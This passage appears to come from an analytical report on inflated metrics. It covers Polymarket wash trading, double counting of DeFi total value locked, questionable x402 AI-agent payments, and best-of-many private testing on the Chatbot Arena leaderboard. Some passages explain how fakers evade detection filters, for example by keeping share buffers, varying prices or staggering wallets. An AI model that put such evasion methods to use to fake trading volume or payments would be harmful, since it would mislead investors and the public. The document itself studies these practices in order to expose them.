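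Sirolly and colleagues also looked at direct transfers, in which one wallet sends money to another without trading. People rarely send thousands of dollars to strangers for nothing, so these transfers are strong evidence that the wallets have the same owner. In October 2024, a wallet called "fengchu" sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The money then spread through a network of 1,028 trading wallets, including the "MAY" group, which later traded $407 million among themselves and with a few outsiders, losing a combined $511. In the last week of October, they accounted for 70% of the dollar volume in Polymarket's sports markets. The algorithm flagged 99.9% of the trading within the network, although it uses no information about transfers.

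This is a good check on whether the algorithm catches real wash traders, but it does little to show whether the algorithm wrongly flags honest traders. The researchers found these groups by looking for wallets with suspiciously similar records, so the test cases were fairly conspicuous.

The wallets' trading speed, which the algorithm also does not use, is better evidence on whether it wrongly flags honest traders. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of those with scores of 0.9 or more typically closed them in under a minute, compared with 6% of those below 0.8. For 96% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers, the price typically moved by less than a cent between opening and closing a position. Honest traders seeking a profit usually need the price to move, so this suggests that most of the high scorers were not trying to make money on their trades.

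None of this provides a complete list of fake trades to measure errors against, so Sirolly and colleagues call their results estimates. For Mt. Gox, the leaked account numbers partly provided such a list.

### What the method misses

The algorithm performed poorly on two of the 18 groups the researchers identified themselves. In one, a wallet called "monasa" repeatedly sold 12,000 shares to three partners and bought them back, while always keeping at least 3,000. The group traded 21 million shares, 95% of them internally, and the algorithm flagged none of this. In the other, 890 wallets traded in triangles, some of which never closed, so several wallets held their shares until the event was decided. That lowered the whole group's scores, and the algorithm flagged only 8.7% of its internal trading, while Victor and Weintraud's method flagged 72%.

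Overall, though, the older method did much worse. Sirolly and colleagues ran a version of it on Polymarket without the 100-repetition rule, and it found only 26.5% of the volume their own algorithm had flagged, while their algorithm found 80.5% of what the older method flagged.

Sirolly and colleagues point out that wash traders could avoid detection by keeping a buffer of shares instead of closing their positions. The low figures for mid-2025 might therefore mean that wash traders had learned to evade detection, or that Polymarket had begun to stop them. A simpler statistic suggests that wash trading did decline. Wash traders usually have to sell shares to reuse their money, and the fraction of volume from wallets that ever sold in a market fell at the same time as the flagged fraction.

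### Who did the faking, and how Polymarket responded

Sirolly and colleagues suggest that customers may have made the fake trades on their own to qualify for free coins, according to Beyoud (2025) in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*. They do not accuse Polymarket of making the trades. Sirolly told Beyoud that peaks in genuine trading follow news about the events being bet on, while peaks in wash trading are more likely to follow rumors about a coin. This timing fits the proposed motive but is not enough to establish it.

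Polymarket still gained from the larger numbers, which investors were watching as they compared it with its rivals. It also chose to count shares as dollars, so it was responsible for that part of the inflation, regardless of who made the fake trades.

A Polymarket spokesperson told Schwartz in 2024 that the company's terms prohibit market manipulation and that its transparency "allows the market to decide". When the study came out a year later, a representative told Beyoud that the company was reviewing it and had no immediate comment.

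Suspicious trading has continued. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (October 2026) quoted a Wired investigation of markets on elections in Ethiopia and Romania. Most of the trading in these markets was on candidates who had little chance of winning and lost. Researchers had identified $284 million of questionable trades in the Ethiopian market. Polymarket told Wired that it "immediately flagged this activity, investigated, and blocked the accounts", but did not explain why the trading had gone on for months.

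### Estimates from 2026

Several researchers have since had to remove wash trades from Polymarket data to study other questions. Fan and colleagues used the network score on markets about geopolitical conflicts. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) applied a much stricter test to 600 markets over four weeks and treated the result as a lower bound on wash trading.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) excludes purchases by wallets that concentrate their trading on a few partners. For each wallet, it sums the squares of the fractions of volume traded with each partner, and excludes the wallet if the total is 0.5 or more. A wallet with one partner scores 1, and one that splits its volume equally between two partners scores 0.5. But a wash trader's wallet that trades equally with three of his other wallets scores 0.33 and is kept. The test also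 excludes an honest newcomer who has made a single purchase from one seller.

| Study | Trading covered | Amount flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Whole platform, to October 2025 | 24.2% of shares |
| Fan and colleagues | Geopolitical conflict markets, to September 2026 | 13.8% of shares |
| Dubach | 600 markets, February 28 to March 27, 2026 | 1% in the median market, 22% in the worst |
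| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | Whole platform | 3.9% of money paid, 17.7% of wallets |

The tests and the markets differ, so these figures do not show that wash trading has declined. None of the three newer studies applied the network score to the whole platform. An updated figure would be valuable because Polymarket has grown so much. Users had traded 29 billion shares by October 2025, while Fan and colleagues count about $110 billion of trading up to September 2026, valuing each share at $1.

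### The four questions for Polymarket's volume

The raw record of Polymarket's trades is on the blockchain, so the company cannot hide it from outsiders. Its competitor Kalshi does not use a blockchain, but it verifies customers' identities, which makes it harder to open thousands of accounts. Kalshi (2026) denied rumors in September of wash trading in its perpetuals, which are contracts without an expiry date. The denial may be true, but outsiders cannot check it with the network test because Kalshi's trading records are not freely available.

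Faking extra volume cost almost nothing. The "MAY" wallets lost about 50 cents per million shares traded. At Mt. Gox's fees, their $113 million of trading would have cost about $1.4 million. Even a small trading fee would therefore have made this kind of faking far less attractive, unless Polymarket refunded it to its most active users.

Polymarket cannot leave out embarrassing trades, because anyone can add up the total, but it can choose which unit to report them in. Readers who want to know how much money changed hands have to calculate it from the blockchain or find someone who has.

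The most useful figure to compare with volume is open interest, the total value of shares in undecided markets. A trader who passes $1,000 of shares between his wallets a thousand times adds $1 million to dollar volume but never more than $1,000 to open interest. To inflate open interest, he has to leave his money tied up. By early January 2025, more than half of the wallets that had ever traded on Polymarket had made their first trade in the two months since the US election, yet open interest had not risen to match. Part of the reason may be unrelated to circular trading, since the presidential markets had just closed and released a lot of money.

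The network score needs a record of every transaction and the accounts on both sides. Without the accounts, nobody can identify a wallet's trading partners, and if some transactions are missing, a wash trader may look like an ordinary customer. Even with a complete log, the method would not work on AI companies' user figures, because chatbot users deal with the company and not with each other, so they have no trading partners to score.

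## Deposits counted twice in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of financial services that run as programs on public blockchains. People deposit crypto-assets in them to earn interest, to borrow, or to supply coins for others to trade. The usual measure of a service's size is total value locked (TVL), the reported value of all the assets deposited in it. Data sites such as DefiLlama publish the TVL of each service and the total for each blockchain. Investors use these totals to compare blockchains, such as Solana with its larger rival Ethereum.

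The arithmetic looks harmless:

TVL = Σ (quantity × price), summed over every asset in every service.

Total value locked (TVL) rises with the price of coins even if nobody deposits anything. A less obvious weakness is that TVL adds up deposits across every service, so it can count the same asset several times if the asset passes through several services.

### How $100 becomes $300

A service that accepts a deposit usually issues a receipt that entitles its holder to withdraw the deposit. The receipt is itself a crypto-asset, and many other services accept it as a deposit.

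Suppose Anna deposits $100 in service A and gets a receipt worth $100. She deposits that receipt in service B, gets a second receipt, and deposits that one in service C.

| Service | What it holds | Its TVL | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anna's $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | A's receipt | $100 | $200 |
| C | B's receipt | $100 | $300 |

Each service has reported its holdings correctly, but the total is three times what Anna deposited. If she unwinds the chain, C returns B's receipt, B returns A's receipt, and A returns her $100.

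Accountants solved this problem long ago for groups of companies. When they combine the books, they cancel any asset of one company that is a debt of another. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of TVL*, apply the same principle to DeFi: A's receipt is an asset for B but a debt for A, so it drops out. (Announcements of AI computing capacity can overlap in a similar way, if a developer and its supplier both count the same data center.)

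In one example using two real services, an investor deposits $1,000 of a crypto-asset in Lido and then deposits the receipt in MakerDAO, which brings the combined total value locked (TVL) to $2,000. MakerDAO will also issue up to $571 of its own dollar-linked coin against the receipt, which the investor can deposit elsewhere. After the original $1,000 has passed through six large services, it is counted as $4,747.

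People have ordinary reasons for doing this, such as borrowing against a receipt or earning a second return on it, so much double counting involves no deceit. But anyone who wants to inflate TVL can use the same mechanism.

### The Saber case

Ian Macalinao, a programmer from Texas, was the chief architect of Saber, an exchange on Solana for stablecoins. These are coins designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. In 2021 he built a second service, Sunny Aggregator, on top of Saber and released it under the name Surya Khosla. Billions of dollars flowed into it within about two weeks. He went on to write a web of connected services while posing as 11 independent developers. His brother Dylan, Saber's other founder, helped make the invented developers seem credible.

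CoinDesk's *Master of Anons* reported the story in August 2022, after its reporters obtained a blog post that Ian Macalinao had written but never published. People close to the matter confirmed that the post was genuine. In it, he described a scheme to maximize Solana's TVL by stacking services so that "a dollar could be counted several times". The article's opening, reprinted in Slashdot's *How a Crypto Developer Faked a DeFi Ecosystem*, dates the post to March 26, three days after hackers took $52 million from Cashio, another of his secret projects.

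The plan depended on the false names. In passages that CoinDesk (2023) later quoted, he wrote that TVL "can only count if protocols are built separately", and that an ecosystem built by a few people looks less authentic. Anyone could see the deposits on the blockchain, but they could not see that one man had written the programs that held them.

By his own count, Saber and Sunny made up $7.5 billion of Solana's $10.5 billion TVL at their peak. Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that chronicles crypto failures, repeats this figure. Only part of the $7.5 billion was double counted. If Saber held only original deposits and Sunny held only receipts from Saber, at most half, or $3.75 billion, was duplicated. The true amount could be higher, because some of the coins in Saber may have been claims on other deposits.

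The confession is much better evidence of intent than statistical tests for wash trading could be. It is weaker evidence of the scheme's effect. Macalinao believed the scheme contributed to the "dramatic rise" in the price of Solana's coin, but other things were clearly pushing Solana up too. Solana's TVL kept growing until November 2021, by which time Saber's had fallen by 64%.

In January 2023, CoinDesk reported that the US Department of Justice was investigating the brothers, citing two people familiar with the matter. Neither the brothers nor the department responded to CoinDesk's requests for comment.

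### What DefiLlama changed

On the day the investigation appeared, DefiLlama stopped including double-counted deposits in its totals by default, though users could still switch them on. Solana's peak TVL on the site fell by a fifth, from $15 billion to $12 billion, according to CoinDesk (2022), although nothing on the blockchain had changed.

DefiLlama's correction is crude because it removes the entire TVL of any service that deposits its customers' assets in another service. If such a service holds $80 of original coins and $20 of receipts, only the $20 is double counted, but the correction removes all $100. Luo and colleagues found that this happened to MakerDAO, which held a lot of original ether (Ethereum's own coin) as well as receipts. The correction also misses receipts held by services outside the excluded category, so the corrected total can be either too low or too high.

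Borrowing can make the same money count more than once. Suppose a user deposits $100, borrows $70 against it, deposits the $70, borrows $49 against that, and so on. His deposits approach 100/(1 − 0.7), or about $333, and his debts approach $233, so subtracting the borrowed coins leaves the original $100. After a hack in April 2026, critics suggested that such looping had inflated the total value locked (TVL) of Aave, a large lending service. DefiLlama's founder replied that it had not, because "borrowed coins are removed from TVL", according to Blockport's *DefiLlama rebuts Aave TVL inflation; Chaos Labs under scrutiny*. Subtracting them does correct for simple loops, but deposit receipts need a separate correction because nobody has borrowed them.

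### Leaving out the receipts

Luo and colleagues propose replacing TVL with total value redeemable (TVR), which classifies assets rather than services. It counts only "plain" assets, whose value does not derive from another crypto-asset. These are blockchains' own coins, coins that give their holders a vote in running a service, and stablecoins backed by reserves outside crypto. TVR leaves out receipts and borrowed coins. Anna's three deposits have a TVL of $300 and a TVR of $100.

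In data on 3,570 services, the gap between total value locked (TVL) and total value redeemable (TVR) reached $139.87 billion on December 2, 2021, when TVL peaked. TVL was then about twice TVR, so roughly half of TVL, the most quoted figure in DeFi, consisted of claims on assets already included in the total.

The ratio of TVL to TVR also moved with the price of ether, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The double-counted share grows when the market rises and shrinks when it falls, so TVL exaggerates both movements.

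TVR still rises and falls with coin prices. It also counts voting coins, which services can create themselves, although Luo and colleagues found that these made up only a small part of the total.

Some researchers argue that counting receipts is not an error. *DeXposure* (2025) calls "double counting" an ambiguous term, because credit always involves several claims on the same asset. When a bank lends out a deposit and the borrower banks the money, this creates a second deposit, and both are considered real. Wu (2026), in *Tokens All the Way Down*, extends this argument by sorting about 10,200 crypto-assets into layers by their number of steps from a base asset. By late 2025, each dollar of base assets supported $4.70 of total claims.

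That multiple is broader than the ratio of TVL to TVR, so it does not show that double counting has more than doubled since 2021. For example, it includes "wrapped" ether, which is ether converted into a format that more services accept. Wu acknowledges that this conversion creates no new purchasing power.

Wu is right that the layers matter for risk. If service A fails, Anna's receipts from B and C lose their value too, and a regulator would want to know how much depends on A. But most people read TVL as the amount of money users have entrusted to DeFi, and counting the receipts inflates that amount. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether it grew because users deposited more money or because someone added a layer.

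### Checking the balances

TVR excludes the receipts, but calculating it still means trusting the underlying data. Luo and colleagues used DefiLlama's breakdown of each service's assets, which DefiLlama gets from small programs called plugins. Anyone may submit a plugin, and the service's own staff are often thought to have written it.

In *Towards Verifiability of Total Value Locked (TVL) in Decentralized Finance*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues (2025) ran these plugins for 939 services on Ethereum as of January 4, 2024, and recorded every request that each plugin sent to the blockchain or to an outside server.

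Most of the plugins (78.6%) used standard queries, which look up how much of an asset an address holds on the blockchain. But 10.5% got some or all of their data from external servers, where outsiders can do little to check it. Some of these servers only index blockchain data, while others appeared to belong to the services themselves. The researchers also found 68 non-standard functions that probably calculate balances. Lido's entire TVL, for example, came from a single function that likely returns a total.

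Another 240 queries appeared in the plugins of more than one service, with the same asset at the same address. This is more direct double counting than Anna's, since two services may be claiming the same balance rather than a receipt for it. These balances peaked at almost $16 billion in late 2021, though the researchers could not confirm that every query contributed to a published total.

They then calculated a "verifiable TVL" for 400 services, counting only what standard queries could confirm on-chain. They took the addresses from the plugins, looked up their balances month by month, priced the assets using trades on the Uniswap exchange, and compared the results with DefiLlama's figures.

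| Average gap between estimate and published TVL | Services | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 94 | 23.5% |
| 5% to 50% | 92 | 23.0% |
| More than 50% | 214 | 53.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, estimates "align with published figures for 46.5% of protocols", a figure that combines the first two rows. This standard is generous, since a service with a published TVL of $100 million would pass with an estimate of $51 million. Under a quarter of the services matched closely.

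The study measures how much an outsider can confirm, which is surprisingly little for data that are supposed to be public. It does not show that the other services inflated their figures, and Saggese and colleagues warn against that conclusion. They could price only 942 of about 12,000 assets, and they missed any balance that a plugin obtained in a non-standard way. The services with the most extreme mismatches were mostly small.

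Verifiable TVL also does not solve the problem of receipts. All three of Anna's deposits are on the blockchain, so the full $300 would count as verified if the researchers could price the receipts. A sound total requires confirming the balances and then leaving out the receipts.

*How is Total Value Locked Computed in Decentralized Finance?* (Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, does some of this. It finds that plain assets made up 84.8% of TVL at the median staking service, which locks up coins to help run a blockchain, but only 36.1% at the median "yield" service, which moves deposits around in search of returns. Sunny was a yield service.

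The extended version also identifies an easier way to inflate TVL. Anyone can create a worthless coin and name it after a famous one, and a poorly written plugin might value it at the famous coin's price. The plugins of 78 services queried such look-alike coins. Some of the coins may be leftovers from testing, and the paper does not show that any service used them to inflate its TVL.

### The four questions for total value locked

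Records of DeFi deposits are as open as any in finance, and in 2021 anyone could have traced deposits from Saber into Sunny. Some users distrusted Sunny because they could not find out who had written it. Public data did not prevent the inflation, because the published figure depended on definitions that the measured parties helped to supply: which addresses belong to a service, which assets count, and whether two services are really separate. DefiLlama reviews plugins before accepting them, which should catch some bad code, but Macalinao deceived people about who had written the services.

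Adding another layer costs little beyond programming and some transaction fees, since the depositor still owns the money. It is also an unusually effective way to inflate the total, because one new service can lead to deposits from thousands of people being counted again. The people who use the extra layers bear much of the risk, as Cashio's depositors did.

A service cannot hide its deposits, but whoever writes its plugin chooses which ones to count, and some data sites list only the services that apply to be listed. The sites also choose what to count. In mid-2026, estimates of Ethereum's total value locked (TVL) ranged from about $60 billion to $170 billion, depending on the site and its settings.

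The best figure to compare with total value locked (TVL) is the number of plain coins in the same services, excluding receipts for other deposits. New layers of receipts and rising prices can increase TVL but not this number. If a blockchain's TVL triples while the number of plain coins stays flat, no new money has come in.

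## Payments by AI agents on the x402 protocol

AI agents can now buy data and computing power without a person approving each purchase. People often gauge how common this is by looking at x402, a payment protocol that launched in May 2025. Because x402 payments settle on public blockchains, the crypto methods apply directly to this indicator of AI adoption.

### How a payment works

The protocol takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s for online payments and that almost nobody used. A purchase has four steps:

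1. A program asks a server for something, such as the text of a web page.
2. The server answers "402 Payment Required", with a price and an address to pay.
3. The program signs a payment and repeats its request.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the payment, records it on the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The server then delivers what the program asked for.

Almost all the money is in USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

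The blockchain records the payment but not the web request. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that this makes an x402 payment look like any other USDC transfer authorized in the same way. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts all such transfers on five blockchains in August 2026, but 88% of the money transferred went through a single service for moving USDC between blockchains.

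Most researchers therefore count only the payments sent by known facilitators. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, and the total fell from $772 million to $44 million. Counts that use the rule agree fairly well. Merit Systems' *x402* (2026) showed 191.5 million transactions worth $52.1 million on July 11, 2026. In September, Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) reported 198.9 million worth $52.7 million. Researchers disagree more about how many of these payments are genuine.

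### $24 million, $3 million or $1.6 million

Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for x402 payments over one 30-day period in early 2026. The protocol's website, x402.org, reported $24 million. Allium, a company that sells blockchain data, found about $3 million on-chain. Lucas Shin, an analyst at another data company, Artemis, removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money around in circles, which left $1.6 million.

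The last step removes suspected wash trades. The first step removes far more money, and Levine attributes this only to immature measurements. The most likely explanation is that the $24 million figure was out of date. It came with a count of 75 million transactions, or 2.5 million a day. Ling and colleagues found 64.3 million payments on Base in November 2025, but only 25.3 million between January and late June 2026. At the end of July, *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) still gave the $24 million and 75 million figures for "the last 30 days", though a live count would have changed. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* also repeated them.

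If the figure dates from late 2025, it is probably inflated by 27.1 million payments that three wallets made to themselves that November. All three wallets stopped within the same two seconds.

Artemis also publishes the share of transactions it considers "gamed". This share averaged 64% between November 9, 2025 and February 7, 2026 and peaked at 90%, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars. Artemis's December estimates were 48% of transactions but 81% of dollar volume, according to an article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC.

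According to another Four Pillars article, written roughly 250 days after x402 appeared, the gamed share of transactions had fallen from around 90% in the early days to the 20% range. If genuine payments had stayed level while the gamed share fell from 90% to 20%, the reported count would have dropped by 87.5%, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.2) is 0.125. Adams (2026) reports in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* that x402 volume fell 93% in 2026, and takes this as a sign that the technology is ahead of demand. The technology may be ahead of demand, but a fall in total volume is poor evidence of that when so much of the earlier volume was fake.

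### Following the money

Ling and colleagues argue that most signs of wash trading are normal for AI agents. An honest agent may pay a seller's fixed, tiny price thousands of times, day and night. On Polymarket, a shared source of money was good evidence that wallets had the same owner, but a company that hosts AI agents may fund all its customers' wallets from one account.

They therefore relied mainly on whether the money ever reached anyone outside a group of linked wallets. They sorted 136.7 million payments on Base, made between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, in this way:

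| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

They call only the first row fictitious. The second row includes an operator called lnpay, whose 337 wallets started with $40 or $50 each and made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address received $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the wallet that had funded the group. The payments could be fake demand or the internal bookkeeping of a company whose customers pay it some other way, but in either case they were not 31.6 million purchases by independent customers.

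The researchers put the value of genuine, independent payments between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all payments outside the first row. The lower figure includes only payments to sellers that were listed in the main public catalog and had no visible link to the payer. This minimum is slightly uncertain because some sellers may have hidden links to their payers.

### Was the payer an AI?

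A wash filter is meant to remove fake payments, but it does not show whether an AI made the rest. x402 does not require an AI, so an ordinary script that buys a weather forecast every hour makes genuine purchases without one. An AI agent could also make fake payments if its owner told it to. Bitquery acknowledges that a blockchain does not record whether an AI controls a wallet, but it attributes 71% of the payments it counted to "agents", largely because the payments were so small.

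Hodge, writing for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, starts with the $52.7 million that known facilitators had settled since May 2025. He removes, in turn, addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This leaves $25.62 million, or 49% of the total.

These screens exclude a new seller with only nine customers, even if all nine are real, but a seller with 337 fake customers passes the third screen. The $25.62 million is therefore better described as payments without obvious anomalies than as confirmed commerce.

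Hodge then applies two tests for AI agents. A wallet passes the permissive test if a facilitator sent its payments, the payments average under a dollar, and the amounts vary. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the wallet either appear in a public registry of AI agents or have paid more than one seller. Wallets that pass the permissive test account for 7.5% of the screened money, or about $1.9 million, and those that pass the strict test account for 0.6%, or about $150,000.

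Both tests are based on the assumption that agents shop around, so a wallet that always pays the same price is probably a script. Hodge concedes that this may undercount agents, because many could have a single purpose. An AI that monitors news for a trading firm might buy from one source at one price all year and fail even the permissive test, so the 7.5% is not a true upper limit. Scripts can also pass the permissive test if the seller's prices vary. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had made 13.2 million payments to a single address at 183,820 different prices.

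x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026), from a small independent site, labels only 20 of about 2,476 recent buyers as AI agents. This is weak support for TRM's low figures because x402watch also expects agents to use several services and vary their behavior.

Among the more active payers, those who bought from advertised services with no link to a known operator paid mostly at certain hours, whereas wallets in linked groups paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. Ling and colleagues interpret the daily rhythm as a sign of human demand. It is good evidence that many of those payments were genuine, but it does not show whether people were using AI agents or running scripts.

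### Why the totals differ

In July 2026, Visa and Artemis put x402's total volume at $15.0 million after removing wash trades and tests. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher total from the same partnership and attributes roughly 90% of the spending to about 4,000 wallets.

| Source | Estimate | Period and coverage | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
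| Visa and Artemis | $15.0 million | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | Suspected wash trades and tests |
| Hodge, after three screens | $25.6 million | May 2025 to September 2026 | Self-payments, bulk flows, sellers with few buyers |
| Hodge, plausibly AI | $0.15 to $1.9 million | Same | Also wallets that do not behave like agents |
| Ling and colleagues | $0.19 to $20.3 million | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | At least the provably fictitious payments |

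Part of the $10.6 million gap between Visa's first total and Hodge's screened total exists because Hodge's covers more than four extra months. The rest probably comes from the filters. Artemis looks for money that moves in circles, which Hodge's screens do not trace. Neither total estimates spending by AI.

Visa's total also covers 109.6 million transactions, which is hard to reconcile with the work of Ling and colleagues. They found only 20.5 million payments on Base that left a linked group, and 49.5 million of any kind on Solana, the other main blockchain for x402. Artemis therefore probably counts tens of millions of payments as real that Ling and colleagues consider internal to a group. (Visa also writes that the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but $15.0 million divided by 109.6 million is about 14 cents.)

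Most of these sources have a commercial interest in the subject. Artemis, Allium and Bitquery sell data, and customers have more reason to buy it if the free figures are unreliable. TRM sells monitoring tools, and Hodge ends by arguing that agent payments will need new compliance systems. Visa paid for its report and is building its own systems for agent payments. According to the Linux Foundation, Visa and Merit Systems both belong to the foundation that oversees x402. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in crypto companies and would usually benefit from enthusiasm about x402, so his low figure is more credible than a high one would have been. Ling and colleagues are university researchers with no obvious commercial stake.

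### Secret and published filters

Artemis does not publish its detection rules because projects might use them to avoid being caught. That is a reasonable worry, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results. When the share that Artemis classified as gamed fell, the fakers may have left or learned to get past the filter. Artemis also keeps changing its rules, which could have affected the figure.

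Artemis counted about 3.6 million real transactions between January 18 and 31, 2026, of which 62% were on the Polygon blockchain. Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets had made 92% of the Polygon payments. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to a single address belonging to AIsa, a platform that sells data to AI agents. Payments from all 30 wallets fell sharply around February 1.

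Four Pillars could not tell whether this was a large test by real agents or an attempt to inflate the numbers. Artemis's filter had evidently classified most of it as real, but outsiders cannot tell why without the filter's rules. Bitquery later found 5.7 million one-cent payments to the same address and described them as a cycle among a few hundred wallets. That makes independent demand less likely, though AIsa's agents may still have collected real data.

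x402watch does publish its rules, in its *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026). It looks for groups of wallets that pay the same price and start within minutes of each other, among other signs, and in early May 2026 it classified 48.9% of volume as real. Anyone can reproduce that figure or dispute a label. A faker can also read the rules, vary his prices and start his wallets on different days.

Although public, the rule used by Ling and colleagues is harder to evade, because someone faking payments has to get the money back without leaving a trail. They could still do so through an exchange, where the researchers stop tracing the money. Artemis could keep its rules secret and have an outside auditor test them on payments of known origin, which would at least show how often the filter is wrong.

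### The four questions for x402 payments

Anyone can read the payments on the blockchain, but only the buyer and seller have the web request records that would show whether the seller delivered anything.

Faking a payment costs the sender almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that network fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base totaled about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. Public sites rank sellers by number of transactions, which gives operators a reason to fake them, much as the hope of free coins did on Polymarket. Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, and the daily number of payments then had its largest sustained fall. Several large groups of wallets shut down that month, so the charge may not have been the only cause.

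Nobody can delete a payment from the blockchain, but whoever publishes a total chooses which facilitators, blockchains and dates to include. Those choices can change the total more than filtering out wash transactions does.

The number of paying wallets is a useful check on payment counts, although it is also easy to inflate. On Base, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 118,764 in November, while payments rose from about 4 million to 64.3 million. Genuine growth would normally bring in more payers. Sellers' own records would be a better check. A company that sells web searches to agents knows how many it has delivered, but it would have to publish the number or let an auditor see it.

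## Private testing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by its users' votes. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities launched it in May 2023, and it soon became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Its operator was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. Even when every vote is genuine, a developer can inflate its ranking by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best score.

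### How votes become scores

A visitor types a request, reads two answers from unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. The Arena calls each comparison a battle. A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a strength β, and the chance that model i beats model j is

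P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The Arena then multiplies each β by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adds 1,000 to get a score R. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of its battles, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been paired.

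### The best of many tries

A score is an estimate, because a model may be lucky or unlucky in the votes it gets. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the main critical study of the Arena, calculates that the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000.

Suppose a developer enters several equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each variant's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest is usually too high. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of 10 scores will on average be 1.54σ above the true value.

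| Variants tested | Expected excess | After 3,000 votes each | After 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 14 points | 25 points |

(Singh and colleagues use the approximation σ√(2 ln N), which is too high for numbers this small. It gives 17.7 points instead of 14 in the last row.)

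In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter compares this to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result. The comparison fits identical variants, but a developer usually trains its variants on different data or with different settings, so some really are better at winning votes.

Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the voting noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the best of ten variants will on average score 32 points above the developer's typical variant. About 29 of those points are a real difference and only 3 are luck. As new people vote on the published model, its score gradually loses the 3 points of luck and keeps the other 29.

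Whether the 29 points count as inflation depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot wants the score of the model on offer, and that model does win more votes. The score may mislead someone comparing two developers if one tested ten variants and the other tested one. It can also mislead a forecaster tracking trends. If a developer went from testing one variant to 27, its published score would rise by about 42 points in this example, even if its typical model had not improved.

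### Counting the private models

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 public models from 42 developers. The Arena's public data leaves out private tests, so they also ran a program that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them.

They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard this way, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. They found ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from any academic lab. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

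Asking a model who made it does not always produce the right answer. Several of the Arena's own experimental systems, which pass requests on to other models, were identified as ChatGPT in their replies. For four of the 27 Meta variants, the identification rests on only one or two replies. But for most of the others, dozens of replies included Meta or Llama, and the Arena's operators, who know the true number of variants, did not dispute the count in their response to the paper.

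The practice probably predates the study. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI overtook it on November 20, and another version of Gemini regained the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have developed a new leading model in a week, so it must have been testing several at once. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post from around the site's second anniversary, confirms that private testing was common, reporting more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

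### How many points private testing adds

Nobody outside the Arena and the developers has seen the private variants' scores, so Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit in two other ways.

The first was a simulation. The researchers drew variants' scores from a bell curve centered on 1,200, recorded the highest in each set, and found that testing ten variants added about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, correctly objects that this result is "entirely driven" by the spread the researchers assumed. Getting 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the paper gives no evidence that real variants differ that much. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27, but the main text still has the older figure.

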